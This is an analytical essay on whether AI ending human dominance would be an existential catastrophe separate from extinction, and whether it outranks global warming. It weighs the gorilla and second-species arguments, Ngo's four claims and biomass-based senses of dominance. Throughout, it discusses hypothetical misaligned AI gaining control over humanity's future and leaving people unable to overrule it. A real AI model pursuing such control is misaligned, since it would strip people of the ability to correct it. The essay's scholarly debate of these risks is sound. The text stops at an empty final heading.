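# Would losing human dominance to AI be an existential threat of its own, and does it outrank global warming?

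## The claim that AI outranks warming

Many people regard global warming as the greatest danger humanity faces. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers and commentators have ranked artificial intelligence (AI) above it. Most of them fear human extinction, caused by an AI or by somebody using one. Another argument is that even if nobody dies, machines more capable than humans might end human dominance on Earth. Its proponents hold that this would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction, and worse than what a hotter climate is likely to bring. Critics reply that nobody has clearly defined "dominance", that AI is unlikely to end it, or that a world in which humans no longer come first could still be a good one.

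### Two statements of the claim

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make current AI possible, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 5 May he told Reuters that AI might end up being "more urgent" than climate change. According to the Reuters text in Inquirer Technology's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023), he did not want to devalue climate change, and called it a huge risk too. The difference for him was that it is easy to recommend a remedy for warming, because things will eventually be all right if people stop burning carbon, while it is not at all clear what anyone should do about AI.

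This is a claim about urgency, and a more urgent problem is not necessarily a larger one. A problem may be urgent because little time remains, or because nobody has a solution and finding one will take years. Hinton seems to have meant both, since in the same interview he said the danger from AI was close enough to justify putting a lot of resources into it at once. Neither reason implies that AI would do more damage than warming. The remedy for warming is easy to recommend but can be very hard to carry out, and people are still burning carbon. Within days, some of the press had confused urgency with size. In Fortune, Daniel (2023) told readers that climate change did not even compare, under the headline *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, which changed "more urgent" to "bigger". Daniel also reported Hinton's worries that AI systems might become more intelligent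 than humans and take over the planet, or that bad actors might use them to gain power. Only the takeover directly concerns human dominance.

*Will AI Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 essay in the US political magazine The American Conservative, makes a bolder comparison. Its author asked an AI system how AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and judged some of the ideas it gave "far more likely than car emissions to end our civilization." The essay is nonetheless subtitled "I'm not convinced (yet)." The author practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, later heard warnings of nuclear winter and climate collapse, and came to distrust predictions of the end of the world.

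The most extreme of these scenarios require AI to become much smarter than humans and to build still smarter versions of itself without human help. The author writes that humans may well lose control of their collective destiny once they are no longer the most intelligent thing on the planet. A system with badly specified goals might then treat people as a construction crew treats an ant hill on the building site. The author compares AI with warming in a single sentence, without estimating either danger. The author's main complaint about climate warnings is that their deadlines passed. The author concedes that failed prophecies are no reason to dismiss the new one about AI, and the same reasoning applies to warming.

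So the essay is weak evidence on the ranking. It is more useful for a scenario near its end, in which AI gradually becomes better than humans at essentially every important activity and people come to depend on systems they neither understand nor control. The author compares this to filing taxes with software whose answer the filer cannot check. The author says this scenario would not be extinction but would vastly diminish humanity. The essay therefore claims that losing control would be terrible even if everyone stayed alive, a claim Hinton did not make in his remarks to Reuters.

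The essay appeared in a month of similar warnings. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that "no other human activity poses this level of danger." His remark, quoted in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, implies that AI is more dangerous than warming, though it doesn't mention warming. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, while President Trump called AI risk a hoax. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* covers both. By October The Star had published an article headlined *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

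The attention a risk gets is a poor guide to its size, though. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. That habit could lead people to overestimate the risk from AI and worry too little about warming, which they have been hearing about for decades.

### The argument in five premises

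Neither Hinton nor the magazine essay makes a full case that losing dominance is a threat in its own right and outranks warming. Such a case needs five premises.

1. **Humans are now the dominant species on Earth.** For this to hold, "dominant" needs a meaning definite enough that humans plainly fit it now and could one day cease to.
2. **Advanced AI may end that dominance.** This needs a believable route from machines' greater ability to humans' loss of control.
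3. **Ending it would be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived.** The loss would have to be permanent, and would have to take with it most of what could make the future good.
4. **Warming does great harm but leaves humans dominant, and is unlikely to be existential.** This needs climate evidence that makes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse improbable.
5. **Loss of dominance is therefore a separate threat, and warming is not the top risk.** This needs the other four premises and also a comparison of probabilities, since a worse outcome can be the smaller risk if it is much less likely.

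Premise 5 is strictly a conclusion, but it has its own number because it does not follow from the other premises. Premise 2 is only that AI *may* end human dominance. If the chance were one in a million, a careful person could accept premises 1 to 4 and still rank warming first. Even if warming is not the greatest threat, it does not follow that AI is. In September 2026, The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* compared fears about AI with fears about the climate and ranked war between nuclear powers above both. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Broad and Metz that an escaped virus worried him far more than an escaped AI.

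Premise 2 also depends heavily on the step from intelligence to control. The American Conservative essay covers that step in a single sentence. The philosopher Toby Ord explains it more fully in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from a book on existential risk. Ord observes that humanity controls its own fate and chimpanzees do not, and traces the difference to humans' mental abilities. If people built machines that surpassed them in almost every domain, they would give up their status as the most intelligent entities on Earth. Ord writes that this alone might not be much cause for concern, because there are many ways humans might hope to keep control. But Ord worries that the researchers working on those ways find them much harder than they expected. A forecast of what AI will be able to do therefore supports only part of premise 2, which also depends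 on whether humans could keep control.

Someone could reject premise 3 and still think AI is a greater danger than warming, because it might kill everybody. They would have to give up the idea that losing dominance is a threat of its own, but not Coxon's warning.

In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) objects to Premise 4 on the grounds that people are already losing lives, homes and ecosystems to climate change while public attention goes to an imagined AI apocalypse. Premise 4 is compatible with these losses. The disagreement is over whether to rank dangers by the harm they are doing now or by the worst they could do. Anyone who ranks by present harm has a strong reason to put warming first, even if AI could one day end human dominance.

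### Global and existential catastrophe

Public figures use the word "existential" broadly. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026) gives no ranking among them. If deepening inequality is existential, the word means little more than "very serious", and warming is obviously existential too. Premises 3 and 4 need a narrower definition.

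A *global catastrophe* does serious harm to people worldwide, but humanity may be able to recover from it. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the potential for a good future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two examples of horrors that humanity could recover from: a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. He added that such disasters are not acceptable just because humanity can endure them, and that they may be the end for persecuted groups. By this standard, an AI system that ruled the world for ten years and then lost power would have caused a global catastrophe. Premise 3 requires that humans never regain their position, or that the damage persists after they do.

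Humanity could lose its potential without going extinct. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent dystopia. Greaves (2023) explains the reason for including such cases in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If a totalitarian regime held the whole world for ever and most people lived badly, the species would survive, but the outcome might still be about as bad as extinction. Greaves also lists extreme climate change, if it permanently and massively cut the number of people the Earth can support. Premise 4 therefore cannot be established by definition, because warming could be existential without killing everyone. How likely that is remains a question for climate evidence.

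On one definition that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of V, the value of humanity's future. V is everything of value that would vanish if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. Suppose AI took charge and people lived on in conditions that preserved nine-tenths of V. Premise 3 would be false, even though humans would have lost their dominance and no doubt something worth having. If only a tenth of V remained, premise 3 would be true. Greaves doesn't specify how large a fraction is needed, and nobody can measure V. Even so, under this definition a defender of premise 3 has to show that most of the value of humanity's future depends on humans being in charge of it.

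Greaves also points out that people living just after a seemingly permanent takeover could not be certain that it would last, so on this definition they could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened. That is one reason to judge an event by the loss of value expected on the available evidence instead of by how things finally turn out. A deeper problem is that the whole approach uses extinction as its measure of badness. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, and they would need a different measure.

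### Whose potential counts

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers an outcome that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Ord's covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The choice of definition makes no difference for most disasters, but it may for a world that machines run well.

Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include machines built by humans. If those machines ran the world well, that potential would be intact, and the end of human dominance would not be an existential catastrophe. Ord's wording, taken at face value, suggests the opposite, because it refers to humanity's potential. People with no power over the future would have little of that potential left, however pleasant their lives.

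Ord's explanation of his definition narrows the gap. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord says the definition centres on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" includes them too. So for Ord, much depends on whether the machines could recognise what is right and act on it. A system that kept everyone fed and contented without grasping moral reasons might satisfy Bostrom's definition but would fall outside Ord's "humanity". Greaves looks for both intelligence and sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. If AI with both replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves allows that the same could be true of a non-sentient AI, as long as it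 went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

These definitions do little to support premise 3. Under Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions, we can't judge the loss of human dominance until we know what replaced humans. Ord's definition, which ties potential to humanity and its descendants, supports the premise better. But Convergence Analysis notes that, under this definition, an existential catastrophe might in principle not be very bad, because unrelated intelligent beings could go on to produce as much value. Anyone using Ord's definition to defend premise 3 would still have to argue that this particular catastrophe would be bad.

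### Three meanings of "distinct"

People who call loss of dominance a distinct threat may mean that it has a different cause, that it is a different outcome, or that it is bad for a different reason.

Greenhouse gases cause warming, and machines that outperform people would cause the loss of human dominance, but this difference proves little because separate causes can lead to the same outcome. If AI systems took control and then killed everyone, the outcome would be extinction, and the loss of dominance would be a stage on the way there. A list of dangers that included both "extinction by AI" and "loss of dominance to AI" would therefore count the same deaths twice.

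A stronger claim is that losing dominance to AI would be a different outcome, in which billions of people are alive and civilisation is running, but machines decide where it goes. Neither extinction nor collapse describes that world. "Permanent dystopia" might describe it if life there were wretched, but then the wretchedness would explain most of what was wrong, and a human tyranny that never ended could be just as bad. The dependence scenario in The American Conservative is an example of this different outcome, and nobody in it is described as poor or in pain.

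A thought experiment can test whether losing dominance is bad apart from the other harms it might bring. In it, people under AI rule are healthy, safe and richer than anyone today, but they cannot overrule the AI. If they have still lost a great deal, losing dominance is bad in itself. Otherwise, it is bad only for what it might lead to, such as extinction or misery, and its place in a ranking depends on how likely those are. Hinton's comparison with climate change can rest on those consequences alone, but the claim that losing dominance would be a catastrophe even in a comfortable world requires the loss to be bad in itself. That claim is hard to compare with warming, because the harms people fear from a hotter climate are mostly deaths, hunger and lost homes, and there is no agreed way to weigh those against a loss of control.

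## What it means for a species to be dominant

Ecologists and people who write about AI both call humans dominant, but they don't always mean the same thing. There are at least four senses that premise 1 could rest on:

- *Abundance*: the species has more members, or more living mass, than others. Biologists can count individuals or estimate tonnes.
- *Effect on the environment*: the species changes land, water and air more than others do. The usual measures are the share of land it has transformed and the share of plant growth it takes.
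- *Prevailing*: the species gets its way when its interests conflict with those of others. The measure is who wins, or who would win if a conflict arose.
- *Steering*: the species works out what future it wants and brings it about. The measure is how closely events follow its plans.

### Abundance

Humans make up too little of life on Earth to count as the dominant species by weight. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) used hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every kind of living thing. The total was about 550 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon. Plants made up about 450 gigatonnes, bacteria 70 and all animals together 2. Humans made up 0.06, or roughly one part in 9,000 of the total. Termites weigh nearly as much as people do, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill.

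Humans do better against other mammals, outweighing the wild ones by more than eight to one. A later study, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), puts humans and their domesticated mammals at about 1,100 million tonnes, counting whole bodies and not just carbon. In the 1850s, humans and their domesticated mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as all wild mammals, whose total weight has since fallen by more than half. *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (Nautilus, 2025) reports that wild animals were only about 5% of mammal biomass by 2020. Weight is an incomplete measure of power, though, because people with guns were already winning almost every contest with wild mammals in the 1850s, when the two groups weighed about the same.

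The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought bacteria had a better claim to dominance than humans. In *Planet of the Bacteria* (1996), he recalls children's books that divided the history of life into ages of invertebrates, fishes, reptiles and mammals, ending with an "Age of Man". In a 1997 interview, which Emerson quotes in *A newfound respect for the microbial world*, Gould said that Earth had been "a bacterial planet" for 3.5 billion years and that bacteria "rule the world". In an extract on the biology blog Sandwalk (2007), he says that people take things of their own size and lifespan as typical of nature. To a bacterium, a human body might look like a mountain to exploit, fairly safe unless penicillin arrives.

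The biomass figures support part of Gould's case. Bacteria outweigh humans more than a thousand times over. Bar-On and colleagues warn that their estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it would be more than a hundred times human biomass. But plants very probably outweigh bacteria, and about 90% of bacterial mass lies deep underground, where populations can take thousands of years to renew themselves. Gould's word "rule" is also misleading, because bacteria don't make decisions, even though they are everywhere and people could not live without them.

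Some biologists have called ants dominant too. Bar-On and colleagues think their figures put such claims into perspective, because all the insects, spiders and other arthropods on land weigh about 0.2 gigatonnes, three times as much as humanity but a small share of animal life. However numerous ants are, they can't stop a builder from taking the ground under their ant hill.

Farm animals are the strongest counterexample to measuring dominance by abundance. At 0.1 gigatonnes, livestock outweigh people, but they are that numerous because people breed and eat them. The Weizmann Institute, an Israeli research centre, presented an estimate of mammal biomass as evidence of "the dominance of humanity and its livestock" over wild mammals, but only the humans in that pairing are dominant. A species can be numerous and well fed while another species decides how its members live and when they die, so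 a large and contented human population would not prove that humans were still dominant.

### Effect on the environment

Human effects on the environment are much more striking. *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues, 1997) concluded that "we live on a human-dominated planet." It reported estimates that people had transformed or degraded 39 to 50% of the land surface. Humanity was using more than half of the accessible surface fresh water and adding at least as much usable nitrogen to ecosystems on land as all natural sources combined. About a quarter of bird species had gone extinct in the previous two thousand years, almost all because of people.

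Another measure is the share of plant growth that humans take. Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, call it a prominent measure of human domination of the biosphere. Researchers add up the plant matter that people harvest, burn or feed to livestock. They then add the growth lost where farms and towns have replaced more productive vegetation, and divide the sum by what would grow if people left the land alone. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, found that the share rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. The Arcadia Foundation's summary of *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gives 30%, but against a different baseline, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary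 boundaries*, combined this measure with one of ecological disruption and concluded that 60% of the world's land is past the local limits for healthy ecosystems.

But these numbers are a poor guide to power. Krausmann and colleagues found that the share stopped rising in the Western industrialised countries in the 1980s, mainly because crop yields improved, yet those countries kept gaining power over nature. Bacteria also score very high on this measure, because they put the oxygen into the early atmosphere, a bigger change than farmers have made.

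A species can also have a large effect on the planet without controlling it. Jane Lubchenco, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, told Oregon State University that human impact made it clear that "the world is literally in our hands." Global warming is a counterexample, because it is one of the largest effects humans have had on the planet and nobody set out to cause it.

### Prevailing in conflicts

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki entry by a group that studies the future of AI, offers a more promising definition. Humans are dominant in that they tend to get their way when they and other animals want the same land for different uses.

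This needs to be broader, because groups compete for more than land, and it needs to cover what would happen as well as what does happen. Gorillas in a reserve keep their forest only because people have decided to let them, and they would lose it if people changed their minds. A group can therefore keep getting what it wants while having no power at all. Where two groups hardly compete, neither dominates the other. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants and moths, in an objection to the idea that intelligence explains dominance.

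By this definition, humans clearly dominate ants and cattle, but their dominance over bacteria is less clear. Penicillin kills bacteria in a patient, but infections still kill people, and nobody could clear bacteria from the planet. Bacteria don't want anything, so they conflict with humans only in the sense that what helps bacteria can harm people. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about animals than about all life.

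Humans 50,000 years ago are a good test of whether a species can be dominant while few in number. Even 11,000 years ago there were only about 4 million people, according to *Circling the drain*, a study of the extinction crisis, which puts the mass of all vertebrates then at some 300 million tonnes. At 50 kilograms each, those people would have weighed less than a thousandth of the total. But Bar-On and colleagues note that human activity contributed to a wave of extinctions between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, which took around half of all large land mammal species. Our World in Data estimates that the mass of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million by 10,000 years ago. Both figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes people who cite estimates of wildlife before the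 extinctions for largely ignoring how uncertain they are.

Humans were still rare and had little effect on most of the planet, but they were starting to win against much larger animals. Wherever hunters were driving mammoths or giant kangaroos towards extinction, humans were prevailing, long before a count of biomass would have shown it. They had not yet reached the Americas, so it would be too strong to call them the dominant species on Earth at that date.

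### Steering the future

Those hunters presumably wanted meat. They prevailed without planning to empty a continent of its large animals, and may never have noticed that they were doing it.

One contributor to Edge, a website of short essays by scientists and other thinkers, says that humans stand out because they can model a future and then act to make it real. The contributor thinks this ability let humans take over the planet, and finds it incredibly unlikely that *Homo sapiens* will still be "the dominant intelligent force on earth" in a thousand years. But the same essay describes humans as greedy, irrational and bad at acting together for the common good, which suggests that they don't use this ability very well.

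*Domesticated Nature* (2007), an article in the journal Science, gives a similarly mixed picture. People have reshaped landscapes to grow more food, avoid predators and make trade easier, and have benefited on average. They have also changed ecosystems in ways they did not foresee, and no one planned the combined effect of all their farms. If premise 1 means that humanity steers the future, it is at best half true, because humans steer it more than any other animal does but much less than "in charge" suggests.

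### What AI could take

Biomass can't measure the dominance of AI, because software has none. An AI system could run the whole planet while human biomass stayed the same, or might even rise. The mass of the hardware wouldn't be a useful measure either. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* reports that the mass of human-made things such as metal, brick and plastic overtook that of all life in 2020, but this doesn't make those materials dominant.

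AI could take over much of humanity's effect on the environment, but the usual measures might not reflect it. If machines made every farming decision and left the fields as they were, people would still eat the crops. The share of plant growth going to human use would stay the same, because it measures how much humans consume regardless of who makes the decisions.

AI could in principle take both the ability to prevail and the ability to steer, or one without the other. If a government follows an AI adviser on every question but could still choose to ignore it, the adviser does much of the steering while humans can still prevail. Humans would have lost both abilities if the government couldn't ignore the adviser even when it wanted to.

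### Is the idea too vague to use?

Critics doubt that "human dominance" refers to anything real, partly because humanity has never acted as one agent, and its members fight each other more than they fight anything else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* finds a "curious assumption" about scale in talk of humans and machines as two sides.

A group can prevail without having a single will. Humans never decided collectively to displace wild mammals. Millions of people wanted fields, meat and timber, and usually got them, and the result was as one-sided as if they had coordinated. But humanity's lack of a single will does weaken the claim that it steers what happens. It also means that a conflict could have humans on both sides. If one country used obedient AI systems to conquer the rest, most people would lose their power, but some humans would still be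 dominant. Human dominance would end only if no group of people, however large, could get its way against the machines.

A related complaint is that most people hold little power already. A poor farmer under a dictatorship has almost no say over the future of civilisation, so it's hard to see what they would lose if a machine replaced the dictator. A defender can answer that power held by some humans has often passed to others. Women in many countries could not vote in 1900 and can now. If people as a whole lost the ability to prevail, the farmer's grandchildren would have no human power to win a share of. This answer is reasonable, but it defends only the possibility of gaining power, which people who have waited generations for their share may not value highly.

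AI is also not a species. AI systems have no common ancestor and do not breed. Rival companies build them for different purposes, and two systems may have no reason to help each other. AI Impacts concedes the point by putting "species" in quotation marks. The argument can do without the word, because it needs only a group, or even a single system, whose aims would win out over human ones. The systems do not need feelings either. A chess program can beat a person without wanting anything in the way people want things, and a conflict requires only that a system works towards one outcome while people want another. But members of a species tend to share needs, which is partly why humans win as a group without planning to. AI systems might not share any, so a defender of the argument has to explain why they would not get in each other's way.

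The last objection, that dominance comes in degrees and nobody could name the day humans lost it, is true, but some cases are still clear. People can tell noon from midnight even though no exact minute separates day from night. Similarly, humans are clearly dominant if they can shut down any AI system, and they have clearly lost dominance if nobody can stop or overrule the machines on anything important.

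The vagueness does cause a problem for premise 3, which describes a catastrophe. If dominance can be lost a little at a time, the harm may also grow a little at a time, and losing a tenth of it might be only a nuisance. So the premise is plausible only for near-total losses, and a forecast that AI will gain *some* influence at human expense does not support it.

### Two uses of the word

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his blog post *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. He wrote that humans and machines would both want "to be the dominant species on the planet and beyond". He therefore thought merging was probably the best case, since humans and machines would then be on one team. AI Impacts lists the post under 2015, but The Nation (2026) dates it to 2017.

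Altman doesn't define dominance, but treats it as a prize that only one side can hold. That fits prevailing in a conflict, which only one group can do, but not environmental effect, which two groups can have at once. His argument is weakest where it assumes that AI would *want* to be dominant. He gives no reason for this, and The Nation reports that by 2026 he was describing OpenAI's products as tools to "augment and elevate people", which would have no such ambition. But the argument may not need the assumption. The hunters of 50,000 years ago were trying to get food, not to become the dominant species. An AI system could likewise come to prevail over humans by pursuing some other goal that people stood in the way of.

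In *The Merge*, Altman also warned that the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do and feeds shaping how they feel, and that gradual processes are hard to notice. If he is right, people may already have lost some dominance. But they can still put their phones down, even if many find it hard, and a group that can take its power back has not lost it in the way premise 3 requires.

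*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal definition of human disempowerment, as the risk that humans lose their "current autonomy and dominance in relation to other beings and the environment". Elsewhere the paper uses "autonomy and/or dominance". People who chose their own work, friends and beliefs but could not overrule the AI systems that governed the planet would have kept much of their autonomy but lost their dominance. They would be disempowered under the "and/or" wording, but it is unclear whether they would be under the "and" wording. The phrase "other beings and the environment" also groups together relationships that could change separately, since humans could go on dominating cattle and rivers on behalf of machines that dominated humans.

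Altman pictures a conflict, but Fernandez and colleagues add that humans might lose their position without a fight. Suppose people came to believe that AI systems were conscious and gave them rights. If some of those systems could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, a society that tried to maximise total well-being would give humans a much smaller share. Fernandez and colleagues doubt that people could keep much autonomy in such a world. They also think it seems inappropriate to say that humans should dominate beings with moral status, so in their view losing dominance is not always obviously wrong. Whether humans had still lost dominance, in the sense of prevailing, would depend on whether they could later change their minds.

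### The sense the argument needs

For the argument to work, dominance must mean the ability to prevail. Humans are dominant if, acting in whatever groups they like, they could get their way on the things that matter most to them even when other animals or AI systems were working towards something else. Premise 1 is true under this definition, with bacteria as a partial exception. The figures for biomass and land use support it only indirectly, because they reflect conflicts that humans have already won.

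Premise 3, however, is about the future, and people fear losing the ability to steer it. A group that loses every important conflict cannot steer the future, so humans would lose whatever control they now have over it if they could no longer win such conflicts. But a group can win every conflict and still steer badly, as humans have done with the climate. So how much humans would lose along with their dominance depends partly on how well they would have used it.

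## The argument that more capable AI would displace humans

Premise 2 is that advanced AI may end human dominance. People usually defend it by comparing humans with other animals. Humans prevail over gorillas, wolves and cattle because humans are more capable, so machines more capable than humans would presumably prevail over humans.

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the comparison its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do. The problem, in the wording AI Impacts quotes, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

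Russell treats this as a problem to solve. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, he calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable". He blames them on the usual way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. People can't write down everything they care about, so a very capable machine built this way is likely to damage something they left out. This diagnosis doesn't depend on the gorilla comparison, which only illustrates what it means to be the less capable species.

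AI Impacts sets out the comparison as what it calls the second species argument. The argument starts from the claim that humans control the world because they have better cognitive abilities than other animals. The middle step is that if another "species" with still better abilities appeared, humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value. The last step is that AI will be that species. The middle step combines two claims that are better kept separate, because humans might lose control of a future that stayed valuable, and premise 3 depends on whether that is possible. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives a version that leaves out value and concludes only that AI will dominate humans.

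The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has an even shorter version. AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with the full range of human mental abilities or more) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic", but he likes the intuition and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. He also points out one of its gaps, which is that people would build AGIs, whereas chimpanzees had no say in what humans would be like. If developers can choose their systems' goals, AI need not treat humans as humans have treated chimpanzees.

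### Ngo's four claims

Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety, has tried to fill the gaps. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he argues that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of four things:

1. *Intelligence*: people will build AI that is much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. *Agency*: these systems will act on their own in pursuit of large-scale, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reinforce goal-directed behaviour and some of the goals will grow in scope.
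3. *Misalignment*: by default the goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. *Control*: the systems will gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Each claim assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all four are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Ngo is most confident about intelligence, then control, then misalignment, and least confident about agency. He gives no numbers, but someone who shared his ordering might choose 90%, 80%, 70% and 50%, which multiply to about 25%. That would be an alarming risk, though the person would still think the conclusion more likely false than true. If they lowered only agency, to 5%, the result would drop to about 2.5%.

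The comparison with animals best supports the claim about control. Humans and other large animals wanted the same land, and humans, who were better at planning, making tools and acting together, got it. The comparison gives much less support to the claim about intelligence, since it shows that intelligence can exceed an ape's but not that engineers can build something well beyond a human's. It doesn't support the claim about misalignment at all, because other animals never tried to design human goals as engineers try to design an AI's.

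The comparison with humans may even count against the argument about agency. Ngo concedes that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence. Natural selection gave humans that drive, because creatures without it left few descendants. Developers train AI differently, and their systems need not end up with a similar drive. Humans are the only known species to have prevailed over all other animals, and they had both intelligence and drive, so we can't infer from their example what intelligence would do alone. Ngo accepts that his reasoning about goals may lean too heavily on the human example, but he fairly adds that it is very unclear how else to reason about a kind of mind that nobody has encountered.

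### Elephants, calculators and culture

Even the evidence that intelligence brings control is open to dispute. AI Impacts' example of elephants, which don't dominate the less intelligent moths, proves little because the two hardly compete. But no ape, dolphin or crow came to dominate other animals before humans did, so intelligence can't have been much of a route to dominance for most of the history of life. A defender can reply that intelligence brings little power until there is enough of it for language and technology, and a great deal after that. This theory fits the facts but is drawn from one species. Nobody knows whether there is another such threshold above the human level or whether extra intelligence would bring only modest gains.

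Another objection is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but have no power. Russell puts this among the arguments that "hardly merit refutation", and it fails as a reason to ignore more general systems. Defenders of the displacement argument still need to say which abilities count, however. Ngo's answer is the abilities humans use to maintain and exert control over the world. Those presumably include planning, persuasion, engineering and organising large groups.

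Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, takes the point further. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them. A machine could therefore be worse than people at several things and still prevail over them. It could also fail to prevail despite being better at many things, if the few it was bad at were decisive.

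A more serious objection is that individual intelligence may not explain human dominance. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of the view that humans owe their success to culture, meaning the knowledge and tools that groups build up over many generations and that no single person could invent. European explorers stranded in the Arctic were as intelligent as anyone, but they starved in places where Inuit families had lived for centuries. If this view is right, intelligence alone might not enable a machine to displace humans.

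But AI may be well placed to benefit from culture. Companies train language models on a large part of what humans have written, so the systems start with much of the inherited knowledge that the explorers lacked. Copies of a program can also share what one has learned much faster than people can teach each other. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AGIs to be important in the transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI. Grace and Young credit human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities", which is compatible with Henrich's view.

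The objection still weakens the comparison with gorillas. Much of human power now comes from property, laws, armies and power stations, all of which people already control. However intelligent it was, an AI would still have to take them or be given them. Early humans faced no such obstacle, because gorillas had built no institutions.

### Do smarter species drive out others?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reject the biological premise of the comparison, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no case apart from the extinctions that humans have caused, but they do know of cases where less intelligent species helped wipe out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause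 a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that species form a web of mutual dependence with no top or bottom, and that natural selection often favours mutualism, in which both sides benefit.

The Devonian plants destroyed other species without being intelligent, but that doesn't mean intelligence is harmless. The second species argument relies on the human case, which is a single case but the only one in which the gap in intelligence was very large.

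Richards and colleagues have a better argument, based on AI's dependence on people. One species usually drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that current AI does none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and data centres, and it can't maintain itself without them. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Richards and colleagues accept that things would be different if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran without people. But they think that is a long way off, and that people could intervene at each major step towards it.

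This protection may be temporary. Companies and countries each gain by automating a little more than their rivals, so the dependence may shrink even if nobody wants it to disappear. A checkpoint also helps only if people notice they have reached it and are willing to stop.

Extinction, the essay's subject, also differs from the loss of dominance. Humans and cattle depend on each other, yet humans dominate cattle completely. Similarly, an AI that kept people alive because it needed them to mend its power stations could still end human dominance. Whether it did would depend on whether people could use its dependence against it. Unlike cattle, workers who know that a machine will stop without them can go on strike. As long as they can organise and refuse to work, humans have not lost the ability to prevail.

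Relations between countries are a milder comparison. Grace and Young point out that powerful countries may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. Rivals with conflicting goals often trade with, deter or grudgingly tolerate each other, because both sides would lose more than they gained by fighting. This gives some reason to doubt that a capable AI would fight. But colonised peoples were as intelligent as their rulers and could learn to use the same weapons and forms of organisation, so they could close the gap in power, whereas gorillas have never closed the gap with humans. Whether AI would be more like a colonial power or more like humans among gorillas depends on how far ahead it got and whether people could catch up.

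### An argument without animals

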